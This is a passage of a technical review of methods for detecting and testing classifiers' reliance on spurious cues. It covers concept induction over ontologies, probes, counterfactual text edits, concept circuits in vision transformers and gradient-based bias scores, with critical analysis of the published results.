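| Contains a waterbird | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5/6 |
| Contains a body of water | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6/6 |
| Contains a lake | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5/6 |

The program inferred "body of water" from the hierarchy, although nobody had marked it in any picture. With a plain list of object names, the only label available would have been "lake", which does not cover the ocean.

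"Contains a waterbird but no meadow" also has a coverage of 6/6. A program that ranks shorter descriptions higher will select the one about the body of water, but its brevity isn't evidence that the unit responds to water. The unit might respond to the colour blue, which isn't in this ontology.

### CELOE and ECII

*Class expression learning for ontology engineering* (Lehmann, Auer and colleagues, 2011) introduced the CELOE algorithm. CELOE searches from general to specific, as in the example, and strongly favours short descriptions. It scores each candidate by using a reasoner, a separate program that draws inferences from the ontology, to find which examples fit. A run can involve thousands of candidates, and these checks take up most of the running time.

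*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) reduces this computation with a program called ECII, which calls the reasoner once per run to find which classes each object belongs to. ECII then scores candidate descriptions by comparing sets. It builds the candidates from a fixed template instead of refining them step by step. Each part has the form "a B that is not a D" and uses at most three classes by default, and ECII joins up to three parts with "or". It keeps only the best-scoring pieces at each stage, so it can miss a good description that CELOE would find.

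By default, ECII also discards any class that occurs in both sets of pictures. In the example, this harmlessly removes "waterbird", because of the duck in the meadow. But if one of the pictures that barely activate the unit had shown a pond, ECII would have discarded "body of water" too.

Sarker and Hitzler compared the programs on ontologies made from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which annotators marked the objects. Accuracy is the share of examples that the description sorts correctly, according to a full reasoner.

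| Statements in the ontology | CELOE time | ECII time | CELOE accuracy | ECII accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 577 s | 2 s | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7,300 | 983 s | 21 s | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 12,193 | 4,500 s (stopped) | 51 s | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 47,468 | 4,500 s (stopped) | 116 s | 0.38 | not calculated |

On the two largest ontologies, CELOE had found nothing more specific than "contains something" after 75 minutes. On each of five small benchmarks from other fields, it was at least as accurate as ECII, and it was faster on four. So CELOE is the better choice when the ontology is small, and ECII is better when CELOE would not finish.

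### Naming units in scene classifiers

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied ECII to a ResNet50V2 network they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and streets. They showed the network 1,370 ADE20K pictures and recorded the activations of 64 units in a layer near the output. Fourteen of the units did not activate for any of the pictures.

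The background ontology was a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. Each picture was linked to it through the names of the picture's marked objects, which had to match class names exactly. The ontology contained only "is a kind of" relations, so it had no "has part" relations that could help separate core features from spurious cues.

Unit 1, for example, had a maximum activation of 10.90, which put the cut-offs at 8.72 and 2.18. ECII's best description of the unit was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Dalal and colleagues treated this label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures from a Google Images search for the label. They used 80% of the pictures to check the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit to at least 80% of its maximum. For unit 1, 165 of 186 crosswalk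 pictures (88.7%) did.

They confirmed 20 labels by this rule. They then applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether those retrieved for the label tend to rank higher than the others. All the labels except "building" passed at $p<0.05$.

| Unit | Label | Coverage | Label's own pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Confirmed |
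|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| 16 | mountain and bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% | yes |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
| 50 | night table | 0.972 | 65.6% | 62.7% | no |
| 60 | paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | no |

Coverage is a poor predictor of which labels will fail. It was above 0.96 for every responsive unit, yet 30 of the 50 labels failed. This may be because a description also gains coverage by excluding pictures that barely activate the unit. If 10 pictures activate a unit strongly and 990 barely activate it, a description that fits no picture has a coverage of 0.99.

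The rule for confirming a label also doesn't account for how often other pictures activate the unit. Unit 43 counts as a detector of central reservations although it responds to 85% of the pictures retrieved for other labels. More than one label can also be confirmed for the same unit. For unit 3, Dalal and colleagues confirmed both ECII's top-ranked label, "night table", and its second-ranked, "pillow", and the pillow pictures activated the unit more often. The unit may respond to bedrooms in general. A developer who read only the top label could look for a nonexistent shortcut involving night tables.

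The published numbers also don't fit the stated cut-off for activation. Of the crosswalk pictures kept for the statistical test, 91.5% supposedly activated unit 1 at 8.72 or more. The mean activation across all these crosswalk pictures would then be at least $0.915\times 8.72\approx 8.0$, but the paper gives 4.17. The percentages look more like the share of pictures with any activation above zero. If so, the median activation for the other pictures should be zero when their percentage is below 50 and positive when it is above 50, which is true of all 20 confirmed units. This is an inference from the published tables, and Dalal and colleagues don't report it. If it is right, a confirmed label means only that at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit at all. The Mann–Whitney test compares the activations themselves, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

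Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with an InceptionV3 network on SUN2012, another collection of scenes. They followed the workflow of *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 study. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test, compared with 19 in 2023. The percentages and medians for all 32 units follow the same pattern as before. The study shows that the method works with a second dataset and network, but it is not an independent replication, because Hitzler also worked on the 2023 study.

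Six of the 32 labels are "snowy_mountain" and two are "skyscraper", and both are also among the ten scene classes. Because this layer is so close to the output, a unit with one of these labels may respond to whatever the network is about to classify as that scene. In that case, the label doesn't identify which features led to the classification.

### Describing background patches in farm pictures

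Dalal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that an ontology of objects can't describe a unit that responds to colour, contrast or the arrangement of lines. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi therefore built an ontology from measurements of the pictures. They also chose networks that showed signs of depending on context. In an earlier study, Dalal and other colleagues had trained networks on whole pictures of crops and weeds, then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel squares from the four corners and the centre. Most squares contained little or nothing of agricultural interest, but on many datasets the networks still classified them better than chance.

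The 2026 study covered five of these datasets, four network designs, three layers in each network and the five patch positions. It had six steps:

1. **Measure the patches.** An image-analysis tool called UDAT described each patch with 338 numbers in 13 families, such as the strength of its edges or the coarseness of its texture.
2. **Build the graph.** Dalal and colleagues divided the range of each number into intervals and encoded the result in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. In their example, a patch has a value of 0.1225 for one Gabor filter, which measures stripes of a given width and direction. An edge links the patch to that value, which belongs to the class for 0.105–0.150.
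3. **Choose the units.** They set aside 30% of the patches and used the rest to choose 50 units per layer. They favoured units whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence.
4. **Search.** Patches with at least 80% of a unit's maximum activation formed $P$. Those with at most 20% formed $N$, except that patches with zero activation dropped out, unlike in 2023. CELOE had 60 seconds for each search, and only its best description went forward.
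5. **Test.** They divided the held-out patches into those that fit the description and those that didn't, and used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the unit was more active on patches that fit.
6. **Check the size of the effect.** A description counted as validated only if $p<0.05$ and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33 in size.

Cliff's delta compares a random patch that fits the description with a random patch that doesn't:

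$$\delta=\Pr(A^+>A^-)-\Pr(A^+<A^-)$$

Here $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the unit's activations on the two patches. If there are no ties, $\delta=0.33$ means that the patch that fits has the higher activation about two times in three.

Each pairing of dataset and patch position produced 4,200 combinations of a unit and a family of measurements, or 105,000 in all. CELOE returned a description for 77,027 of them. Of these descriptions, 48,013 were testable, and the rest were too general or left fewer than three held-out patches on one side. Of the testable cases, 13,164 (27.4%) passed both criteria.

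For Zernike moments, a family of shape measurements, CELOE returned only the description "Thing". The 60-second limit may have been too short, because this family has 72 numbers per patch, more than any other. CELOE had similarly stalled on the largest ADE20K ontologies.

### How solid the validated cases are

The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. If none of the 48,013 descriptions were related to their units, about 2,400 would be expected to reach $p<0.05$ by chance. Since 22,332 did, chance can't explain most of them. If the p-values are sound, chance accounts on average for at most about 18% of the 13,164 validated cases, and probably less because the effect-size rule removes some false positives. A developer still needs stronger evidence than $p<0.05$ before acting on an individual description.

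Dalal and colleagues also set the interval limits from the lowest and highest values in all the patches, including the held-out ones, so the held-out data helped define the descriptions it was later used to test. The effect is probably small, because the limits don't depend on activations and so can't by themselves create a link between a unit and a description. Setting the limits from the other 70% would have avoided the problem.

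The validation rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in the next group and 12.0% in the deep layers. Part of this fall comes from the choice of tests. Dalal and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families to test at each layer, and it assigned the two with the highest validation rates, edges (64.5%) and Gabor filters (60.9%), only to the middle layers. But the rate also fell within some of the families tested at every depth. For Tamura features, which measure coarseness, contrast and direction, it fell from 55.2% to 33.6%.

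Middle layers often respond to edges and textures regardless of what the network has learned to classify, so a high rate there isn't a sign of a shortcut. The patches are also unusual inputs, because a 20-pixel square becomes very blurry when enlarged to fill the network's input. A unit may respond differently to the same background in a whole picture.

### Validation rates and context dependence

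Dalal and colleagues found no tendency for networks that depend more on context to have more validated descriptions. We might expect one if concept induction could diagnose that dependence. Cassava, which they classed as highly context-dependent, had the lowest validation rate, and Sugarcane, which they classed as moderate, had the highest. The ratios in this table are calculated from their figures.

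| Dataset | Category | Patch accuracy | Chance | Points above chance | Ratio to chance | Validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | high | 33.6% | 20.0% | 13.6 | 1.68 | 19.2% |
| OpenSprayer | high | 70.2% | 50.0% | 20.2 | 1.40 | 22.0% |
| Oxford flowers | low | 1.7% | 0.98% | 0.7 | 1.73 | 28.0% |
| WeedCrop | high | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 1.82 | 29.0% |
| Sugarcane | moderate | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 1.86 | 40.5% |

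The result depends heavily on how we measure context dependence. Dalal and colleagues subtracted chance from patch accuracy, and the difference has a rank correlation of −0.1 with the validation rate. If we divide by chance instead, Sugarcane becomes the most context-dependent dataset and the rank correlation is 0.9. Neither measure is clearly right. Division limits a two-class dataset to a ratio of 2, while subtraction makes a dataset with 102 classes look nearly free of context dependence even when its accuracy is 73% above chance. Five datasets are too few to settle the question. The chance figures also assume that all classes are equally common, and the paper notes that class imbalance explained part of the earlier patch results.

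The gap between Cassava and Sugarcane comes almost entirely from the effect-size rule. The tests reached $p<0.05$ in 54% of cases for Cassava and 55% for Sugarcane, but only 36% of the significant Cassava cases had a large enough effect, compared with 74% for Sugarcane. One likely reason is that Cassava has about 21,400 pictures and Sugarcane about 3,000, and weak associations reach significance more easily in a larger sample.

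The validation rate measures only how often simple measurements of a patch predict a unit's activation, so even a perfect correlation would not make it a measure of reliance. Patch accuracy doesn't measure reliance either, because a network may use the soil when a patch contains nothing else but not when the leaf is visible. None of these studies changed the soil behind a fixed leaf, or changed any other cue while keeping the rest of the image the same, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations don't establish which features influence the classifier's decisions.

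Their descriptions are also hard to classify as core or spurious. A Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150 could come from the veins of a diseased leaf or from the furrows behind it, so someone would have to look at the patches to find out. "Contains a body of water" is much easier to act on, because the developer can see which cue to change in the pictures and which unit to switch off to test whether the predictions change.

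## Confirming that predictions depend on the cue

A suspect edge in a class–concept graph is only a reason to run a test, because a network can contain information about a cue without using it. Suppose the last layer of a bird classifier produces two numbers, one for the shape of the bill and one for the amount of water. The classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a "waterbird" score. A duck on a lake produces (1, 1), and the same duck in a wood produces (1, 0). **All the numbers are invented.**

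| Weight on bill | Weight on water | Score on lake | Score in wood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A probe can detect the water equally well in both cases, but only the classifier with a weight of 1.5 relies on it. More generally, if removing the water changes the activations by a vector $d$ and the classifier's weights are $w$, the score changes by $w\cdot d$. A probe works whenever $d$ is detectable, regardless of $w$.

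The same mismatch occurs in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers fine-tuned to count objects. These networks keep one vector for each patch of the picture and another for a *class token*, an extra position that collects information about the whole picture. Huang and Chang copied activations from a run on one picture into a run on another to see whether the answer changed, and trained probes to predict the count from the same activations. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of patches containing objects had a strong effect on the answer, although the probes predicted the count from them poorly. In the final layer, the probes predicted the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their activations had no effect. One likely reason is that these networks usually compute the answer from the class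 token, which receives nothing from the patches after the last exchange of information between positions.

Training without a shortcut doesn't necessarily remove the cue from the activations. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) found that visual patterns used by a shortcut-trained model were still separable in a model trained without the biased data. Detecting "water" with a probe after retraining is therefore not evidence that the retraining failed.

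Developers can test whether a classifier relies on a cue in three ways. They can compare existing examples with and without the cue, edit only the cue in an example, or change the internal features that seem to carry it. Comparing existing examples is the weakest test because other differences between them can explain the result. Editing removes most of those differences, and changing internal features can also show which parts of the network transmit the cue's influence.

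### Probes that detect something else

Another problem is that a probe for one concept may have learned to detect a different one. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 kinds of object and a ResNet50. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe using only horse-free pictures, to separate 50 that the first probe had wrongly marked as containing a horse from ordinary ones.

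Averaged over all concepts, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate on new pictures, and the probes trained without the concept were 74% accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The directions of the paired probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", different objects from similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The similarity figure partly reflects how Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose the pictures. They took those that scored highly in the direction of the ordinary probe, so a probe trained on them would tend to point the same way whatever the ordinary probe had learned. The accuracy figure is harder to explain away, but it doesn't prove that everything the probes shared was spurious. Some of the false horses may have been cows, which also have four legs and a coat of hair, so the probes may have shared some real properties of horses. Still,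 the result shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects the named concept. Much of a "water" probe's accuracy could come from boats, reeds or an open horizon.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking which part of the picture a probe relies on and comparing it with an outline of the object. This would catch a "water" probe that responds to the sky. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object more generally to testing concepts one at a time, because this flags concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with one another. If boats and water usually appear together, separate tests will tend to flag both, even if the classifier uses only the water.

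### Comparing existing examples

The simplest way to test whether a classifier relies on a cue is to check examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. If a classifier relies on water to identify waterbirds, it should mislabel landbirds as waterbirds more often when they are photographed on water than on land.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used this as a screen for text classifiers. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, so a classifier could use that word instead of comparing the sentences.

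UNMASK finds candidate cues with a language model rather than a knowledge graph. The model reads unlabelled examples and writes each cue as a short rule that a program can run, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". UNMASK then looks for associations between the cues and the labels, and keeps those that appear again in separate data. For each remaining cue, it takes examples whose correct label is not the one associated with the cue, and compares how often the classifier still predicts the associated label when the cue is present and when it is absent.

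Suppose that 100 sentence pairs contain "never" but are not contradictions, and the classifier calls 38 of them contradictions. It makes the same mistake on 60 of 400 pairs without the word. **These numbers are invented.** The rates are 0.38 and 0.15, and the rate for all 500 pairs is $98/500=0.196$. The two-proportion test gives

$$z=\frac{0.38-0.15}{\sqrt{0.196\times0.804\times\left(\frac1{100}+\frac1{400}\right)}}\approx5.2$$

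A one-sided test at the 5% level needs only 1.64, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the word "never" may still have no effect. The same totals could arise if the classifier tends to answer "contradiction" whenever the two sentences share few words:

| | With "never" | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Few shared words | 35 of 70 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Many shared words | 3 of 30 (10%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
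| All pairs | 38 of 100 (38%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

In each of the first two rows, "never" makes no difference. The overall rates differ only because 70% of the pairs with "never" share few words, compared with 12.5% of the others. A larger sample would raise $z$ without fixing this. Splitting the data by the number of shared words would reveal the problem, but only if somebody had recorded that number. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that other differences could explain a positive result, so they use the screen only to decide which cues to test further.

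### Editing the cue

The next stage of UNMASK makes counterfactual pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite each example to remove the cue while keeping the example's meaning. For instance, "The museum never opens on Sundays" could become "The museum is closed on Sundays". The program runs the rule again to check that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label still applies. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives an explanation and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

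For example $j$, let $x_j$ be the original text, $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ the edited text and $y_k$ the label associated with the cue. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta p_j=p(y_k\mid x_j^{\text{cf}})-p(y_k\mid x_j)$$

If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.90 to 0.72, then $\Delta p_j=-0.18$. UNMASK counts a cue as used if the mean fall is larger than 0.03 and is significant in a paired t-test. The test compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between examples, such as the number of shared words in the table above, no longer affect the result unless the edit changes them too.

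A strong association in the data is a poor guide to what a particular classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues from MNLI on two pretrained language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, training each network three times. They confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three cues for "contradiction" affected BERT but had effects below 0.03 on RoBERTa in every run, although both networks were trained on the same data and would therefore have had the same graph of associations. Another cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by 10.01 in the data, but they did not confirm it for either network.

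Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. Label changes like those in the other six could make a classifier seem to depend on a cue it ignores. If an edit accidentally turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, an accurate classifier should lower its probability for "contradiction". If this happened in 6% of pairs and lowered the probability by 0.8 each time, the mean would fall by 0.048, which is more than the required 0.03. Small confirmed effects therefore need a closer look at the edits.

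When an example contains several cues, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the test measures their combined effect. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten cues passed this joint test for both networks. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time and kept the others, one of the ten failed for BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. Thirteen word cues in two datasets had enough examples to test, and none passed. They consider this the correct result, because words such as "excellent" are part of what the label means. But a classifier should rely on core features, so their explanation doesn't account for the lack of an effect. A simpler explanation is that when an edit changes "excellent" to "superb", the review is still positive and the classifier can use the new word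 instead. The test shows that the particular word was replaceable, but not whether the cue is core or spurious. The experiment also used only one network, trained once on each dataset.

The rules in UNMASK divide the training examples into groups, which Ravuru and Srivastava balance for retraining. For BERT on CivilComments, retraining the final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Using all ten cues, including the one that failed the single-cue test, gave 70.7%. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so confirmation added little here, though it excluded only one cue.

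### Reading a graph from the network's weights

Editing shows that a cue affects the output, but not how. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to trace the path from cue to output with *concept circuits*, which are influence graphs for vision transformers. Each node is an internal feature that people can try to interpret, and each edge is an estimate of how strongly one feature affects another in a later layer.

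Each layer of a transformer updates its vectors in two ways. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. A *cross-layer transcoder* is a second model that learns to imitate the MLPs. At layer $l$, it converts the MLP's input $x^l$ into a long list of features $z^l$, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the MLP's output $y^l$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

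$$z^l=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}z^{l'}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds to later layers, and $\phi$ sets most features to zero. Chen and colleagues interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

To find the edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, they add up everything $s$ writes to the layers in between, written $L_{st}$, and measure how well it matches what $t$ reads:

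$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{l\in L_{st}}W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

This number depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it can be large for two features that are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues correct for that by multiplying it by the share of cases in which both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=\Pr(a_s>0\text{ and }a_t>0)\; w_{s\to t}$$

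Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features. For example, a raw weight of 4 becomes 0.04 if the features are active together 1% of the time, while a raw weight of 1 becomes 0.20 if they are active together 20% of the time.

To check that the edges reflect what the networks use, Chen and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the largest edge weights and fixed each at its average activation, so it no longer carried information about the picture. They compared this with removing random features and with choosing features by only one part of the formula. The table shows mean accuracy for three networks: CLIP, DINO (which learned from pictures without labels) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

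| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Largest corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights identified the most important features in all three networks. Removing these features had the clearest effect in CLIP, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, while removing random features raised it slightly to 0.66. But the important features for a school bus should include its wheels and windows, so the experiment supports the edges as a measure of influence without showing which influential features are spurious.

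### Flagging a shortcut in a concept circuit

Chen and colleagues use a separate rule to distinguish spurious features from causal ones. They find the feature with the most influence on a class, then measure how often earlier features are active with it in pictures of that class from three collections. They call an earlier feature spurious if its edge weight is high but it is rarely active in those pictures, and causal if both numbers are high. In the network trained on ImageNet labels, the rule flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which earlier research had also identified.

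The rule would miss many ordinary shortcuts because it works only if the reference pictures break the correlation that misled the classifier. If most pictures of waterbirds in all three collections contain water, a water feature with a high edge weight counts as causal. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the correction to the edge weights. Chen and colleagues introduced the correction because a large raw weight between features that are rarely active together is often meaningless, yet they also treat a large weight with little joint activity as the sign of a shortcut. Someone still has to remove each flagged feature separately and check whether the prediction changes.

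Another limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the transcoder imitates only the MLPs and reflects attention indirectly. This matters especially for backgrounds because information from a patch of lake reaches the patches showing the bird through attention.

### Removing background features from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to correct a classifier built on CLIP. They extracted one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the bird and that features in only one identify the background. When classifying a new picture, they fixed the background features at their averages and left the classifier's weights unchanged.

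They compared the result with SpLiCE, which describes CLIP's final representation as a mixture of words and lets a user delete some of them, such as "bamboo" and "forest". They also repeated their own procedure with two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
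| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The 11.0% gain that the paper claims is 11 percentage points, the difference between 0.71 and SpLiCE's 0.60. Compared with no intervention, accuracy rose by 23 points for waterbirds on land but fell by three points for landbirds on land.

Some of this gain could come from the classifier answering "waterbird" more often in general. Removing random active features had a large effect in the opposite direction, which shows that an intervention can shift the balance between the two answers. As a rough guide, if the classifier's scores for each group follow a normal curve of the same width, lowering the score needed for "waterbird" until landbird accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.95 would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to about 0.64. Under this assumption, such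 a shift could account for about 16 of the 23 points without any change in how much the classifier relies on the background.

The table has results only for birds on land. Results for landbirds on water would help distinguish the two explanations. If the classifier relies less on the background, its accuracy on these images should rise, but if it just predicts "waterbird" more often, its accuracy should fall.

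### How far into the network a cue can be removed

An intervention on internal features can also fail because it is applied at too late a layer. *Inference Dynamics* measured this on Waterbirds and UrbanCars by running a classifier on a picture and on a copy with the cue removed. It replaced the picture's activations at the cue's position with those from the copy, one layer at a time, and then ran the rest of the network as usual.

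Let $z_c(x)$ be the score for the class predicted from the original picture, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ the score for the same class without cue $q$, and $z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}$ the score after the replacement at layer $l$. The share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Suppose a duck's "waterbird" score is 6 on a lake and 2 without it. If replacing the lake's activations at an early layer gives a score of 2.4, then $W_l=3.6/4=0.9$, and the replacement has removed most of the effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 5.6, then $W_l=0.1$. **These scores are invented.**

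The study used only cues whose removal from the picture lowered the score by at least 0.5, so every cue had passed a counterfactual test. It defined *lock-in* as the point where $W_l$ falls to 0.20 or below and stays there for at least three consecutive tested layers. Between 86% and 93% of the cases reached lock-in, depending on the dataset and network. The median lock-in depth was between 0.57 and 0.66 of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's position before the replacement stopped working.

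The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. This removal happens inside the network, after the classifier has processed the lake, so the lake's influence persists in activations outside its original position. Removing the lake from the picture itself would leave no such influence. Some lock-in is unavoidable in a vision transformer that predicts from the class token. The procedure never replaces that token, so changing the other positions after the final layer can't affect the prediction. This doesn't explain why lock-in begins well before the final layer, or why it also occurs in ResNet-50, which has no class token.

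A negative result depends on the layer tested. If removing "water" from the lake's position in a late layer changes nothing, the classifier may still rely on the water, having processed it in an earlier layer. Editing the picture avoids this ambiguity.

*Inference Dynamics* also includes a correction called Evidence Reset. One small added network selects a layer before lock-in, and another estimates what the activations would have been without the cue. The original classifier stays frozen. The study measured the cue's remaining influence as the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction without the cue, divided by the same distance before correction. The results are averages for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

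| | Waterbirds, remaining influence | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.89 | 75.8% | 0.92 | 47.7% |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 0.27 | 91.4% | 0.30 | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 0.14 | 93.8% | 0.17 | 77.3% |

So about a seventh of the cue's influence remained on Waterbirds and a sixth on UrbanCars. However, by the paper's definition, a classifier with no correction should score exactly 1, because the two distances are the same, but the reported values are 0.89 and 0.92. The comparison between the two reset methods is therefore probably more reliable than the absolute values.

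### Finding the cue from the classifier's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, developed a method that uses a frozen classifier and held-out pictures with class labels, but needs no graph or list of concepts. For each class, it cuts patches from the pictures that the classifier assigned to that class, and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the patches' activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. On Waterbirds, the method used ten patterns per class, some of which corresponded to backgrounds such as the sea.

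For each of the classifier's mistakes, the method then calculates the gradient, which shows which way to move the activations so that the correct answer becomes more likely. It moves them one step in that direction, without changing the network's weights. The step may switch on the "sea" pattern if the classifier missed a waterbird, or switch it off if the classifier called a landbird a waterbird.

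For each pattern $k$ and class $y$, let $E_{\text{FN}}$ be the share of missed examples of the class in which the step switches the pattern on, minus the share in which it switches it off. Let $E_{\text{FP}}$ be the share of examples wrongly assigned to the class in which the step switches it off, minus the share in which it switches it on. The bias score is the average:

$$S_{y,k}=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}})$$

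Suppose the step switches "sea" on in 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and off in 12 of 20 landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, with no changes in the opposite direction. The score is $\tfrac12(0.75+0.60)=0.675$. Vitry and colleagues treat any pattern scoring above 0.55 as a likely spurious cue. They chose this threshold after seeing that patterns above it on Waterbirds came mostly from the background.

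The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still has its core features, so the classifier probably missed it because the spurious cue was absent. This can fail when the core feature is hard to see. If a duck faces away from the camera, the step may activate a "bill" pattern, which the method will count as evidence of bias. A high score shows that the classifier would use the pattern to correct its mistakes, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is part of the label's meaning.

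As a further check, Vitry and colleagues removed the high-scoring patterns from the activations at inference. The table gives the mean and standard error of worst-group accuracy over ten runs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 43.4 ± 2.5% |
| Random patterns removed | 43.7 ± 8.5% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |
| High-scoring patterns removed | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 53.8 ± 4.1% |

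The Waterbirds result is convincing evidence that the method found something the classifier relied on. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the known spurious cue. That result is less clear, because the effects of removing random patterns varied enough that they could account for the gain. The patterns the method found also matched gender only weakly. They seemed to describe hair shape and length, which may be partial proxies for gender.

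### What each method needs in advance

UNMASK, concept circuits and the gradient method can all reduce the need for human annotation, but each still depends on some information about the cue or the labels.

| Method | What it needs | How the cue gets its name |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | Labelled texts, and language models to propose, edit and check | A language model writes it as a rule |
| Concept circuits, to find a cue | A trained transcoder and pictures of the class from other collections | A person looks at the most active pictures |
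| Concept circuits, to remove a background | A trained transcoder and training pictures sorted by background | It is known beforehand |
| *Inference Dynamics* | The cue's position in every picture, and matched pictures without it for analysis and training | It is known beforehand |
| Gradient method | Held-out pictures with class labels, including enough mistakes | A person or an image-labelling program looks at the patches |

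UNMASK can't test a cue that nobody can write as a rule, such as a writing style. The gradient method relies on the classifier's mistakes on held-out pictures, and there may be few of these if the pictures have the same correlation as the training set. *Inference Dynamics* can precisely measure reliance on a known cue but can't discover new cues.

The comparison also weakens the case for using a graph at this stage. On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues needed to know which pictures had land and water backgrounds, and they chose what to remove using only the lists of features in the two circuits. Vitry and colleagues used no background labels and gained 18 points on the hardest group, compared with 23 for the circuits, from a similar starting accuracy. The two studies used different networks, so these gains don't show which method is better. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same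 classifier and pictures, and report accuracy on all four groups.

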